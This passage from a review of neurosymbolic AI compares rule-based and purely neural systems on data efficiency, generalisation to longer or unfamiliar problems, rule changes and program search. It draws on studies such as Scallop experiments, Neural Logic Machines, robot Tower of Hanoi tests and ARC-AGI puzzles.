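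Li and colleagues' most dramatic comparison uses a simplified version of the game Pac-Man, in which a character has to reach a flag without touching a ghost. A plain network succeeded in 84.9% of test games after 50,000 training games, while a Scallop system succeeded in 99.4% after only 50. However, the Scallop program contained the rules of the game, which they acknowledge the plain network didn't have. They also divided each picture into the 25 cells of the game's grid, so the Scallop system's network only had to identify what was in one cell at a time. The experiment shows how valuable this knowledge is when a developer has it, but not how much of the thousandfold reduction in training games came from the rules and how much from the grid.

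### The same network with and without rules

A better test comes from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre. In *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025) compared two systems that used the same kind of network to process the inputs. One used further neural layers that learned to produce the answer, while the other used a Scallop program to derive it. They then reduced the training data on four tasks. Each cell gives the accuracy without rules, then with rules.

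| Task | 5% of the data | 10% | 25% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three digits | 17.8% / 91.7% | 27.9% / 94.5% | 93.1% / 96.4% | 97.5% / 97.8% |
| Counting the 3s and 4s in three images | 93.0% / 95.0% | 96.0% / 96.8% | 97.8% / 97.8% | 98.8% / 98.7% |
| Classifying CIFAR-10 photographs | 41.1% / 30.1% | 50.1% / 41.5% | 58.8% / 51.6% | 77.2% / 71.3% |
| Recognising spoken words | 44.6% / 42.1% | 57.9% / 55.8% | 75.6% / 74.8% | 86.2% / 87.7% |

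On three-digit sums, the rule helped a lot when data were scarce and hardly at all when they were plentiful. To reach 93% accuracy, the plain network needed 25% of the data and the system with the rule needed between 5% and 10%, so the rule cut the data requirement by a factor of 2.5 to 5. On five-digit sums, the plain network got only 28.3% right even with all the data, compared with 96.3% to 96.8% for the system with the rule.

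On the task of counting 3s and 4s, the plain network did nearly as well as the neurosymbolic one at every amount of data. Richards and colleagues conclude that rules usually save data only when some answers are much rarer than others, but their own results cast doubt on this. If all digits are equally common, the most common sum of three digits is 75 times as frequent as the rarest, and the most common answer in the counting task is 64 times as frequent as the rarest. Yet with 5% of the data, the rule improved the score by 74 percentage points on sums and only 2 on counting.

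Rare answers also can't explain the failure on five digits. Sums that each account for less than 1% of examples together make up only 6% of examples, so a network could get all of them wrong and still score 94%. A more likely explanation is that addition is harder to learn from examples, because the answer depends on the exact value of every digit, whereas counting only requires recognising two of them. The plain network also treated the sums as unrelated categories, without any information that 13 comes between 12 and 14. A network designed to output a number might have needed less data, but Richards and colleagues didn't test one.

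### Where the rules didn't help

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Richards and colleagues described each class in a table of 11 yes-or-no concepts. A deer, for example, is an animal and a mammal with hooves and antlers, and a horse is the same without the antlers. They hoped that sharing concepts between classes would help, since a network can learn what wheels look like from pictures of cars, trucks and aeroplanes.

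The table roughly doubled the amount of data needed. The system with rules got 41.5% right with 10% of the data, while the plain network got 41.1% right with 5%. One problem is that photographs often don't show the features listed in the table. The table distinguishes cats from dogs only by cats' retractable claws, which a small photograph is unlikely to show. It also lists wheels for aeroplanes, but these may be folded away in flight.

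The table also doesn't reduce what the network has to learn. In the digit task, the rule does the adding, so the network doesn't have to learn addition. But a photograph of a cat is already labelled "cat", so a plain network only has to recognise cats, while the neurosymbolic system has to get 11 separate judgements right to reach the same answer.

Rules didn't help identify leaves either, although the concepts for leaves are easier to see. Richards and colleagues had 40 images for each of 11 species and, like Stein and colleagues, used edge, shape and texture as concepts. The plain network got 86.3% right and the neurosymbolic versions between 80.9% and 85.0%. They didn't reduce the data further because they had so little to begin with, but rules are supposed to be most useful with a dataset this small, at 440 images.

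For speech, the program spelled each of 13 words as a sequence of up to six sounds. The neurosymbolic system was slightly better with all the data and slightly worse with less. It reduced the accuracy gap between well-represented and under-represented groups of speakers in all three low-data tests, for example from 5 percentage points to 3 with 5% of the data. This is useful if it holds up in other experiments, but it doesn't show that the system needs less data.

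### Distorted inputs, attacks and a shortcut

Richards and colleagues also tested the fully trained systems on distorted inputs, such as images with fog or blur, and on deliberate attacks, in which an attacker who knows the whole system calculates the tiny changes to the input most likely to cause a wrong answer. The table below shows the accuracy that remained, calculated from the drops in accuracy they report, again with the result without rules first. It uses the neurosymbolic version with the highest ordinary accuracy on each task.

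| Task | Distorted inputs | Attacked inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three digits | 50% / 63% | 80% / 91% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 62% / 58% | 2% / 2% |
| Leaves | 60% / 62% | 35% / 18% |
| Spoken words | Not reported | 29% / 13% |
| Pathfinder | Not reported | 21% / 1% |

The attacks were stronger on some tasks than on others, so only the two numbers within a cell are comparable. On sums, the rule helped against both distortions and attacks, probably because the plain network's learned addition has weaknesses an attacker can exploit and an exact addition program does not. On leaves and speech, the neurosymbolic system was easier to attack, even though its ordinary accuracy was about the same as the plain network's.

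In Pathfinder, the system has to decide whether a dashed curve connects two dots in a small image. The network is meant to identify where the dots are and which neighbouring pixels are joined, and the Scallop program then searches for a path between the dots. When trained on all the data, the systems were about equally accurate, at 72.6% without rules and 73.4% with them. Li and colleagues had earlier reported a 4% gain over a plain network on this task.

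Richards and colleagues plotted the network's reports and found that they were unrelated to the dots or the curve. The network reported almost the same pattern for every image, switching a single dot on or off to make the program output "connected" or "not connected". In effect, it had learned to do the whole task itself, and the program only passed on its answer. This reasoning shortcut explains why the rule brought no gain in accuracy. It may also explain why attacks worked so well, since an attacker only has to make the network change its report of that dot. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the neurosymbolic system, but its readable symbols made the problem easy to spot.

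The study covers one programming language and fairly small networks, so other designs might do better. It is still the most informative evidence here because it includes tasks on which the rules failed.

### Nineteen patients

Medicine is an obvious place to try to use less data, because scans are expensive and privacy rules make them hard to share. In *Knowledge-injection for small-cohort medical image learning*, Mertens, Pfister and Höhme (2026) trained a small network to detect cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver, using MRI scans of only 19 patients. They used clinical knowledge to choose which measurements the network received, penalised it for breaking clinical rules, and trained it on altered examples designed to make it break them.

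Choosing the measurements worked consistently better than the usual approach of computing a large set of image statistics. The other two methods brought small gains that varied widely with how the patients were split between training and test sets. Such variation is unsurprising with so few patients. Dividing 19 patients into five test groups leaves about four in each, so one changed diagnosis moves a group's accuracy by about 25 percentage points.

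The study reasonably supports asking doctors which measurements matter. It provides weak evidence that logical rules help and little evidence about whether a reasoning layer does, because the most reliable gain came before any rule was applied. A study with more patients could show whether the small gains are real.

### Counting the knowledge as well as the examples

Critics can object that a neurosymbolic system needs no less information and just gets more of it from the programmer. Advocates sometimes explain the lower data requirement in much the same way. Yang writes in *Working towards explainable and data-efficient machine learning models via symbolic reasoning* that learning with symbols can be efficient "because we are utilizing our existing knowledge". The list of concepts is also knowledge. Before training starts, the developer of a system that reads digits has already specified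 that there are ten kinds of symbol, that each image contains exactly one, and that nothing else in the image affects the answer.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how much being given the rule can help. They trained digit recognisers on weighted sums, such as twice the first digit plus five times the second. When the systems were given the weights, the recognisers got more than 98% of digits right, even with ten digits in each sum. When the systems had to learn the weights too, the best recogniser got 98% with two digits per sum, but only 61% with three and 51% with four.

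Pretraining on 16 labelled digits made up for much of the missing knowledge, raising the best results to 97% with three digits and 78% with four. A developer who doesn't know the exact rule may therefore do better to spend ten minutes labelling images than weeks trying to work out the rule.

For someone with a practical problem, the objection matters only if the knowledge is expensive. A rule pays for itself when

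cost of writing the rule < number of labels saved × cost per label.

MNIST provides 20,000 groups of three digits if each image is used once. At that size, the Richards results imply that the addition rule saves between 3,000 and 4,000 labels at about 93% accuracy. At ten cents per label, that saves $300 to $400, a good return on one line of code. A set of rules for reading scans that saved 300 labels at $20 each would have to cost less than $6,000 to save money. Rules that several projects can share are easier to justify. The CIFAR-10 table could not save money because it increased the number of labels needed.

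The objection is more serious for the scientific claim that neurosymbolic systems learn more efficiently, but it also applies to their rivals. A pretrained model may need only a handful of examples in its prompt, as in the experiments by Stein and colleagues, but it has already been trained on other data. Some neurosymbolic systems also benefit from earlier training, such as the Concept Learner, which relied on 4,000 images with objects marked by boxes.

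A fair comparison would give both systems the same labels, the same prior training and images divided up in the same way, and researchers would put equal effort into tuning each. They would also give the plain network the content of the rule in a form it can use. For example, they could use the addition program to generate millions of sums and train the network's upper layers on them before training it on any images, much as A-NeSI does. If the neurosymbolic system still needed fewer labelled images, the explicit rule would account for the saving. If the difference disappeared, the saving would have come from the information in the rule, and developers could get it without a reasoning layer.

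The researchers should also report how many examples each system needs to reach several levels of accuracy, and repeat the training with different random samples. Results from a single amount of data can be misleading. On three-digit sums, the rule's advantage was 74 percentage points with 5% of the data, 3 points with 25% and 0.3 points with all of it, so a researcher could make the advantage look large or negligible by choosing how much data to use.

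## Whether these systems generalise beyond the training distribution

The addition rule holds for numbers of any length, in any handwriting. A system that contains the rule can still get a long or blurred sum wrong, because a neural network has to read the digits first. How well these systems generalise therefore depends on whether the change since training is in the length or combination of familiar parts, the appearance of the inputs, or the rules.

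### Longer chains of family relations

CLUTRR, the collection of family stories on which Stein and colleagues tested Scallop, grades its questions by the number of facts a reader has to combine, up to ten. If a story mentions Alice's brother Bob and Bob's daughter Carol, a reader has to combine two facts to work out that Carol is Alice's niece.

Li and colleagues trained a Scallop system on questions about how people in a story are related. The training questions took two or three facts to answer, and the test questions took up to ten. RoBERTa, a language network, picks out the relations in the text. The program contains 92 handwritten facts about how relations combine, such as that a father's mother is a grandmother, and a rule for applying them. When the story links one person to a second and the second to a third, the rule uses these handwritten facts to derive how the first person is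 related to the third. The program can feed each conclusion back into the rule, so a chain of ten facts needs no extra rules.

On longer chains, the neural networks in the comparison lost accuracy steeply, while the Scallop system lost it more slowly. The system's rule works as well for ten steps as for two, but RoBERTa gets only about 85% of the relations right, and a longer chain gives it more chances to make a mistake. If its mistakes were independent and any one of them made the answer wrong, the system would get about 72% of two-fact questions right and about 20% of ten-fact questions. This is a rough estimate, because a story can support the same conclusion in several ways and a wrong relation sometimes leads to the right answer.

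### From twelve blocks to fifty

Marra and colleagues base their cautious optimism about generalisation on two other sets of experiments. For the earlier set, reported in *Neural Logic Machines*, Dong, Mao and colleagues (2019) built a network whose structure imitates logic.

The network stores facts in tables of truth values between 0 and 1. A property such as "is the ground" has one entry per object, and a relation such as "is on" has one entry per pair of objects. Suppose the network has to find the blocks it can move, which are those with nothing on top. For each block, it takes the highest "is on" value among the pairs with that block underneath, which serves as the logical "there exists". Taking the lowest value serves as "for all". A small trained network then combines such results, using the same parameters for every block. Because the number of parameters doesn't depend on the number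 of blocks, a network trained on 12 blocks can run on 50.

Dong and colleagues trained it on small problems and compared it with a memory network, a 2015 neural design that looks up stored facts one after another. This table shows how often each system completed each of three tasks.

| Task | Size in training | Size in test | Neural Logic Machine | Memory network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting a list by swapping numbers | Up to 12 | 50 | 100% | 90% |
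| Rearranging blocks to match a target | Up to 12 | 50 | 100% | 0% |
| Finding a path through a graph | Up to 12 | 50 | 100% | 12% |

The Neural Logic Machine sorted 50 numbers in 45 swaps on average, which is about the minimum for a list in random order. The memory network needed 987. On ten questions about family trees and graphs, the Neural Logic Machine made no mistakes on problems five times as large as those in training, while the memory network's accuracy on the large problems ranged from 44% to 98%.

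These results are impressive, but the network was given exact symbols and did not have to extract them from raw data such as images. Its input included a comparison of every pair of numbers in the list. Dong and colleagues point out that with this information, swapping any pair that is in the wrong order will eventually sort the list. They also had to start training on easy problems and then move on to harder ones.

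The rules that the trained network learned are stored in its parameters, where a person can't read them, and Dong and colleagues leave extracting them to future work. The experiments therefore support building logical structure into a network, but not keeping an explicit reasoning layer. Someone who expects networks to learn the reasoning could also cite the experiments, since the network needed only a design that treats every object alike.

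### Why long sums still go wrong

The other experiments start from images. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Neural-Symbolic Joint Training*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a digit recogniser and searched for the rules of addition at the same time. They trained the system on pairs of three-digit numbers and tested it on numbers of up to 20 digits. They compared it with DeepProbLog, which they gave the correct rules, and with two neural networks that process a sequence step by step: an LSTM and a differentiable neural computer (DNC), which has an external memory.

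The last column below, which isn't in their paper, shows the accuracy each system would need on a single digit to get these scores, if errors on separate digits are independent. For two five-digit numbers, for example, it is the tenth root of the score.

| System | 5 digits | 10 digits | 20 digits | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 91.2% | 82.9% | 68.6% | 99.1% at every length |
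| DeepProbLog with the rules | 89.7% | 80.9% | Timed out | 98.9% at both lengths |
| DNC | 87.6% | 74.8% | 57.1% | 98.6% to 98.7% |
| LSTM | 81.6% | 61.1% | 35.1% | 98.0%, falling to 97.4% |

The jointly trained system's accuracy per digit stays the same however long the numbers are, as we would expect if it had learned the right rule and its only errors came from misreading digits. Liu and colleagues also trace most of its errors to misreadings. When they built the test numbers from digit images the system had seen in training, its score on 20-digit numbers rose to 91.9%.

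But the DNC's accuracy per digit hardly changes either. It does worse on long numbers mainly because small errors accumulate, not because its method of adding fails. Its accuracy per digit probably holds steady because every system received the digits one column at a time, starting with the ones. Each step then looks the same however long the number is, and presenting the data this way already supplies much of the method for long addition. The experiment is good evidence that a system can learn a rule that extends to longer numbers, though the evidence that the rule has to be explicit is weak.

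The same arithmetic limits any system that reads before it reasons. If a recogniser gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

P(all *n* digits right) = *pⁿ*.

A system that recognises each digit with 99% accuracy reads two 15-digit numbers correctly 0.99³⁰ = 74% of the time. If noise reduces that accuracy to 90%, it reads two 2-digit numbers correctly only 0.90⁴ = 66% of the time, and two 15-digit numbers 4% of the time. Even with a perfect addition rule, the recogniser would need an accuracy of about 99.97% per digit to get 99% of the 15-digit sums right.

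Real errors often come in clusters, which changes how many sums are right. If each photograph shows a whole sum, and the camera ruins one photograph in ten but takes the rest perfectly, accuracy is 90% per digit and also 90% per sum. Explicit rules can also catch misreadings when the input contains redundant information, which an ordinary sum does not. The last digit of a payment card number, for example, depends on all the others, so a program can detect any single wrong digit and request another photograph.

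Liu and colleagues also tested their method on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a tower of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The system's task was to predict the best next moves from a picture of the pegs. It needs to compare only the top disks, however many lie underneath.

The DNC did as well as the jointly trained system, at about 95%, when the sequences of moves were longer than in training but there were no extra disks. When the number of disks rose from five in training to seven or nine, the jointly trained system got 86%, the LSTM 79% and the DNC 67%. This is better evidence for the symbolic approach than the sums are, because the presentation of the puzzle gave the networks no cue to ignore the lower disks. None of the systems could reliably finish a tall tower. Nine disks take 511 moves, and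 even a system that got 99% of moves right would complete them without an error only 0.6% of the time.

### Unfamiliar appearances

A reasoning layer does little to help when inputs differ from the training data only in appearance. Systems with exact rules performed much worse on the distorted images in the study by Richards and colleagues and on the inputs to which Stein and colleagues added noise. Pretraining the concept extractor on broad data is a more obvious remedy than improving the logic.

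Systems whose symbols describe how the input was produced may be an exception. *Drawing out of Distribution with Neuro-Symbolic Generative Models* (2022) presents DooD, a system that represents a handwritten character as a series of pen strokes. After training on MNIST digits alone, it could represent characters from other collections, and did so much better than the systems it was compared with. An unfamiliar letter is a new combination of familiar strokes. The approach suits handwriting, but it is less clear which parts would serve as strokes in an image of a foggy street, and someone would have to find a similarly short list of parts for each kind of image.

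### What networks have learned to combine

The classic evidence that neural networks combine familiar parts badly comes from SCAN, a small artificial language that Lake and Baroni introduced in 2018. Its commands translate into actions, so "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. Their networks got more than 99% of commands right when the test commands were a random sample. In another experiment, they trained networks on "jump" by itself and on every kind of command with the other verbs. When tested on commands such as "jump twice", the best network got only about 1% right. When the training commands required up to 22 actions and the test commands 24 or more, the best network got about 21% right.

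Neurosymbolic systems have since done very well on SCAN, although they usually have knowledge of this kind of task built in. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni did without this built-in knowledge. They trained a transformer, the design behind today's language models, on a long series of small tasks in which the meanings of the words kept changing. Memorising the meanings didn't help, so the network had to learn to use a new word after seeing a few examples. It then got more than 99% of the "jump" commands right without any explicit rules.

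The result disproves the idea that standard networks can't learn to recombine words. This training consisted of practice at exactly the skill in the test, which brings the test closer to the training distribution, but children get such practice too. However, the same method failed every time on commands that required longer sequences of actions than any in training.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple revived the argument in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave puzzles to language models that write out their reasoning, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. The models solved Tower of Hanoi puzzles with only a few disks but failed almost completely at around ten.

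A small, constant error rate can make accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi collapse suddenly as disks are added. A tower of *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution. A solver that makes 99.9% of its moves correctly would complete seven disks 88% of the time, ten disks 36% of the time and fifteen disks practically never. But a constant error rate doesn't explain why the models Shojaee and colleagues tested wrote less reasoning instead of more near the point of collapse, or why putting the solution method in the prompt barely helped.

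The best-known rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), came from Alex Lawsen, who credited Claude as an author. It argued that the models had run out of room to write thousands of moves, that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that models could write a correct program for the Tower of Hanoi when asked. Lawsen later said he wrote it partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes. The paper is right about the impossible puzzles, which Apple's researchers shouldn't have counted as failures. Its argument about space is weaker, because the roughly thousand moves needed for ten disks would have fitted.

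The point about programs matters most for this debate because a model that writes and runs a program solves the problem by handing the exact steps to an explicit procedure, as advocates of neurosymbolic AI recommend. A program for the Tower of Hanoi takes a few lines and works for any number of disks. Requiring a model to list every move itself tests a different ability.

Voting can also control these slips without a solver. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues completed a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, they called a small language model several times and chose the answer by vote. If each call is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong only about 0.03% of the time, and more votes reduce this further. However, the researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task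 into single moves, so the model only had to carry out each step.

The models in Apple's paper are now far behind current ones. The 2026 olympiad scores and the Fermat proof both required long chains of exact reasoning, although Lean rejected every false step in the Fermat proof. These results make it hard to argue that networks can't reason at length, but they are weaker evidence of generalisation beyond the training distribution, because nobody outside the companies knows how closely the training data resembled the problems.

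### A robot arm and four blocks

In robot experiments, researchers can control what a system is trained on. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared a neurosymbolic system with π0 at playing the Tower of Hanoi with blocks, using a simulated robot arm. π0 is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a large network that turns camera images and instructions directly into movements.

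The neurosymbolic system learned the Tower of Hanoi puzzle from 50 demonstrations of single stacking moves and never saw a complete game. *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (2025), which introduced the design, gives the rule the system learned for legal moves: a disk can move if nothing is on top of it, nothing is on top of its destination, and the destination is larger. The rule doesn't depend on the number of disks, so a planning program can use it to search for solutions to towers of any height. Separate small networks carry out each move.

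Duggan and colleagues trained π0 further on 300 demonstrations, half of them complete games with three blocks. One version received only the instruction to play the game, while a planner gave the other the correct next step each time. The "expected" rows are calculated from the success rate on single moves, assuming that each move succeeds or fails independently.

| Test | Neurosymbolic | π0 alone | π0 with planner |
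|---|---|---|---|
| One move | 99% | 87% | 60% |
| Three blocks, 7 moves | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Expected for 7 moves | 93% | 38% | 3% |
| Four blocks, 15 moves | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Expected for 15 moves | 86% | 12% | Under 0.1% |

On three blocks, the neurosymbolic system scored 95% and π0 scored 34%. Both results are close to the expected figures, so the neurosymbolic system won mostly because it was better at picking up and putting down a block, rather than at planning. Duggan and colleagues also attribute π0's failures mainly to clumsy execution, such as repeatedly missing a grasp. Besides supplying the rules of the puzzle, explicit structure may have helped with execution, because each small network saw only the position of the blocks relevant to its move.

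The four-block game is the real test of generalisation because neither system was trained on one. π0 did worse on it than its clumsiness predicts. It tended to start as in the three-block game, moving the first block to the right-hand platform, but the four-block solution starts with the middle platform. The version with the planner made the same mistake even though its instructions were correct, so the network that carries out the plan evidently didn't follow it.

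In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus reads the experiment as an extension of Apple's findings, in that VLA models solve small versions of the puzzle but fail as it grows. That reading fits the four-block result but not the three-block games, which π0 usually lost through missed grasps.

The comparison covers one puzzle and one neural model, which dates from 2024. The neurosymbolic system also had help that π0 lacked, including a separately trained object detector and human labels that linked the states in the demonstrations. Duggan and colleagues also tested language models as planners. Given pictures of the start and the goal, GPT-5 produced an optimal plan in 42 of 50 cases and an invalid one in the other eight. Two much smaller models never produced a valid plan. They conclude that such models are unreliable planners, but an 84% success rate from a 2025 model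 is a poor basis for conclusions about current ones.

Neural robot controllers have improved as well. *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026) describes a trial-and-error training method that raised a VLA model's success on LIBERO-Long, a standard set of longer tasks, from 17.3% to 97.6%. The result shows that a network can become reliable over many steps with such practice, but not that it could stack four blocks after practising with three. In the same month, Chavan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation*, still described VLA models as brittle in long procedures. They give the model an explicit graph of the steps and a record of which ones it has completed. *NS-VLA* (2026) similarly directs a VLA model with a plan and a pointer to the current stage. Both designs use symbols to keep track of the task but rely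 on the network for skill, which is where π0 fell short.

### When a new rule works at once

An explicit layer has the clearest advantage when a rule changes, because someone can edit the rule and use it immediately. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, tested this with agents that learn to reach a goal. They started with DreamerV3, a purely neural system. It learns a world model, which predicts what will happen after each action, and the agent can practise inside these predictions. DreamerV3 also learns to predict rewards, which ties it to the goal it trained on.

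In the new version, the network predicts a few symbols, such as the agent's column and row in a maze, and a written function calculates the reward from them:

P(goal reached) = P(column is the goal's column) × P(row is the goal's row).

If the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to the goal's column and 0.8 to its row, the agent has reached the goal with probability 0.72. The user can move the goal by entering new coordinates, without changing the rest of the model, including what the network has learned about walls and turning.

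Tamassia and colleagues trained agents to reach the top-right room of a four-room maze, then moved the goal to the bottom-left room. They ran similar tests in a three-dimensional maze and in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Without further learning, a planner using the learned model succeeded in 75.6% of 135 attempts. The same planner with a perfect simulator succeeded in 79.3%, so most of the failures came from the planner's limited search rather than the learned model. When the agents could also practise using their own predictions, they adapted almost immediately to all five new tasks. DreamerV3 adapted to only one, even though it received rewards recalculated for the new goal.

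Those agents had the correct symbols for every state during training. With labels for only some states, such as the centre of each room, the success rate was 69.6%. Tamassia and colleagues warn that without any labels, the network may learn a reasoning shortcut, and a new rule will then reward the wrong things, much as the car's shortcut became dangerous in the ambulance.

A new rule also has to be written with the existing symbols. If they record only the agent's position, nobody can write a goal that depends on which way the agent is facing. The world also has to work as it did before. If someone moves the walls of the maze as well as the goal, the agent's predictions will be out of date and it will need new experience.

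Even when symbols are correctly grounded, the system may not recognise them accurately enough for a new rule. A recogniser that learns from pairs labelled only with the larger digit gets little training on 0s. If its owner changes the rule to "report the smaller digit", 0 becomes the right answer for 19% of pairs, and the recogniser's weakness on 0s, which hardly mattered before, often causes errors. Rule changes often bring new inputs as well. A tax office that adds a rule for farms will start to receive farm accounts, which its document reader may never have processed.

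### Separating misreading from bad reasoning

Most of these experiments don't separate errors in perception from errors in reasoning. A system that fails on a long sum may have misread a digit or added wrongly, and only the addition error bears on whether it needs an explicit reasoning layer. A better test would run every system twice, once on images and once on the correct symbols.

After the training data for all the models had been collected, the researchers would invent a few dozen small rule systems, such as strange kinds of arithmetic with handwritten signs, so that none could appear in that data. Every AI system would get the same written rules and the same few examples. One would also have the rules coded by hand as a program. Another would be a network trained on other invented rule systems, as in Lake and Baroni's later work. A pretrained model would be tested in two versions, one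 that can write and run programs and one that has to work out the answer itself. To keep the comparison fair, the AI systems would use the same concept extractor wherever their designs allow it.

The training examples would have three steps, and the tests would have 5, 20 and 100. Given the correct symbols, the handwritten program would get everything right if it had no bugs. If the networks' accuracy also stayed close to 100% at 100 steps, an explicit layer would have no advantage under compositional shifts, and its supporters would have to justify it by auditability or cost. If the networks' accuracy fell with length, that would count against the view that networks will learn exact reasoning by themselves. The results would most favour combining pretrained models with programs if the programs the model wrote worked as well as the handwritten one.

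On images, the researchers would measure the recogniser's accuracy per sign, *p*, and compare each system's score with *pⁿ*. They would then blur the images. Systems that share a recogniser should lose about the same amount of accuracy. If the one with explicit rules lost much less, the view that logic can't make up for poor perception would need revising. Finally, they would change a rule and count how many new examples each system needed to get back to *pⁿ*. The handwritten program should need none. If it fell short on images but not when given the correct symbols, its concepts would probably be the cause.

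## When the rules must be learned too: program search and the ARC-AGI puzzles

In most experiments on neurosymbolic systems, a person supplies the rules, such as the addition rule in the digit task. If nobody knows the rule, the system has to find one from examples. Program search treats a rule as a computer program and looks for one that turns every example input into its matching output.

### Why short programs, and why they are hard to find

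Suppose the examples are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4. The program "double the number" fits both. So does "if the number is 1, answer 2; otherwise, answer 4", which just stores the examples. To favour the first, a search can give shorter programs a higher probability before it looks at the examples:

P(program | examples) ∝ P(examples | program) × P(program),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". If a program involves no chance, P(examples | program) is 1 when it fits every example and 0 when it doesn't, so the most probable program is the shortest one that fits. A program that stores its examples gets longer with each new example, while "double the number" stays the same length.

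Length isn't always enough to choose between programs. "Raise 2 to the power of the number" also fits both examples and is about as short as doubling, but given a 3, it returns 8 while doubling returns 6. Choosing between them requires another example or some knowledge of what people usually mean.

The number of possible programs also grows exponentially with their length. *The Price of an Explanation* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues, 2026) uses a language of 91 functions for solving grid puzzles. Even ignoring the choice of inputs for each function, there are 91⁵, or about 6.2 billion, chains of five functions. A computer that checks a million chains per second could check them all in under two hours, but would need about 1.2 million years to check every chain of ten.

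### How DreamCoder shortens the search

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, describe a system that reduces the search in two ways. It adds useful pieces of code to its own language, which makes later programs shorter, and it trains a neural network to guess which functions a new task will need. The difficulty of the search is roughly

breadth^depth,

where depth is the number of steps in the program and breadth is the number of functions worth trying at each step. Suppose a task takes 12 steps in a language of ten functions, which gives 10¹² candidates. If ten new functions let the system write the same program in four steps, there are 20⁴ = 160,000 candidates. If the network then narrows the choice to four likely functions at each step, only 4⁴ = 256 are left.

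DreamCoder learns in cycles. While "awake", it searches for programs that solve its training tasks, starting with those its neural network assigns the highest probability. In one "sleep" phase, it looks for code that its solutions share and adds this to its library if doing so makes the library and solutions shorter overall. In the other, called "dreaming", it generates random programs from the library, runs them to produce examples, and trains the network to infer each program from its examples. This can produce as many training examples as the network needs without human labels.

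In one experiment, the system practised on 109 tasks involving lists of numbers and built a library of about 20 functions. One of them finds the largest number in a list, and a later one uses it to find the *n*th largest. After six cycles, the system could sort a list with five function calls, by finding the *n*th largest number for each *n* in turn. The search for this program took less than ten minutes. The same program has 32 calls in the starting language, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for it would take more than 10⁷² years.

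The ten minutes don't include the earlier cycles, in which the system built the functions it needed. DreamCoder can learn a new task from a handful of examples, but only after practising on tasks that share parts with it. People also chose the functions the system started with.

### ARC-AGI and a puzzle about yellow crosses

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published a collection of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, that tests whether a system can work out unfamiliar rules. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. Each puzzle typically shows three pairs of coloured grids, and each pair shows a grid before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the changes and apply it to a new grid. A grid has up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver gets two attempts, and every cell must be right.

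Every puzzle has a different rule. The puzzles require only "core knowledge" that children usually have by the age of four, such as what an object is and how to count, and no language or specialised knowledge.

Here is a simplified version of one puzzle, with Y for yellow and B for light blue:

```
Before         After
. Y . . Y      . B . . Y
Y Y Y . Y      B B B . Y
. Y . . Y      . B . . Y
```

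The rule is to turn yellow crosses light blue and leave other yellow cells alone. A program can do this by checking every cell. If the cell and its neighbours above, below, left and right are all yellow, the program colours all five light blue. For the real puzzle, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues' system found a program that reproduced all three worked examples and gave the correct answer for the new grid.

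But the small example also fits the rule "turn every group of five yellow cells light blue". The two rules give the same answers until a grid contains some other group of five, such as a straight line. The solver therefore has to guess which rule the puzzle's author intended.

These puzzles are relevant to all three claims for neurosymbolic systems. A solver that writes a program produces a rule that people can read. It has only about three examples to learn from, and because each puzzle has a new rule, it can't just reuse an old one. However, the puzzles don't test whether a system can learn to recognise things in images, such as a red light, because the input is already a grid of exact colour codes.

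A harder collection, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. According to *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026), ARC-AGI-2 leaves out puzzles that brute-force search can solve, and its puzzles usually combine two or more rules. People spend a median of 2.3 minutes on an attempt. Besides its training puzzles, it has 120 public puzzles for evaluation and 240 hidden ones. Scores on the hidden puzzles are more trustworthy, because developers can study the public ones and a model may have seen them during training.

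### Writing a program or predicting the grid

A solver can also predict the answer grid cell by cell, without writing a program or stating a rule. In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods while keeping almost everything else the same. They trained copies of one small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the same puzzles, some to write Python programs and others to predict grids. To get enough puzzles, they wrote 100 programs by hand and had a language model recombine them into 100,000 more. Each handwritten program solved a puzzle and generated new grids for it.

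The two methods solved similar numbers of test puzzles, but mostly different ones. This wasn't chance, because copies of the same method trained from different random starting points tended to solve the same puzzles. Programs were better at counting and at combining several operations, while direct prediction was better at perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical.

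Li, Hu and colleagues then combined the methods. Their larger system generated 20,000 programs per puzzle and kept those that reproduced the worked examples. If none did, it used direct prediction, which always gives an answer but can't be checked against the examples. On 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, programs alone solved 38%, direct prediction 43%, and the combination 56.75%. The average person solved 60.2%. Generating so many programs took a lot of computation, and a version that generated only a few hundred per puzzle solved 14%.

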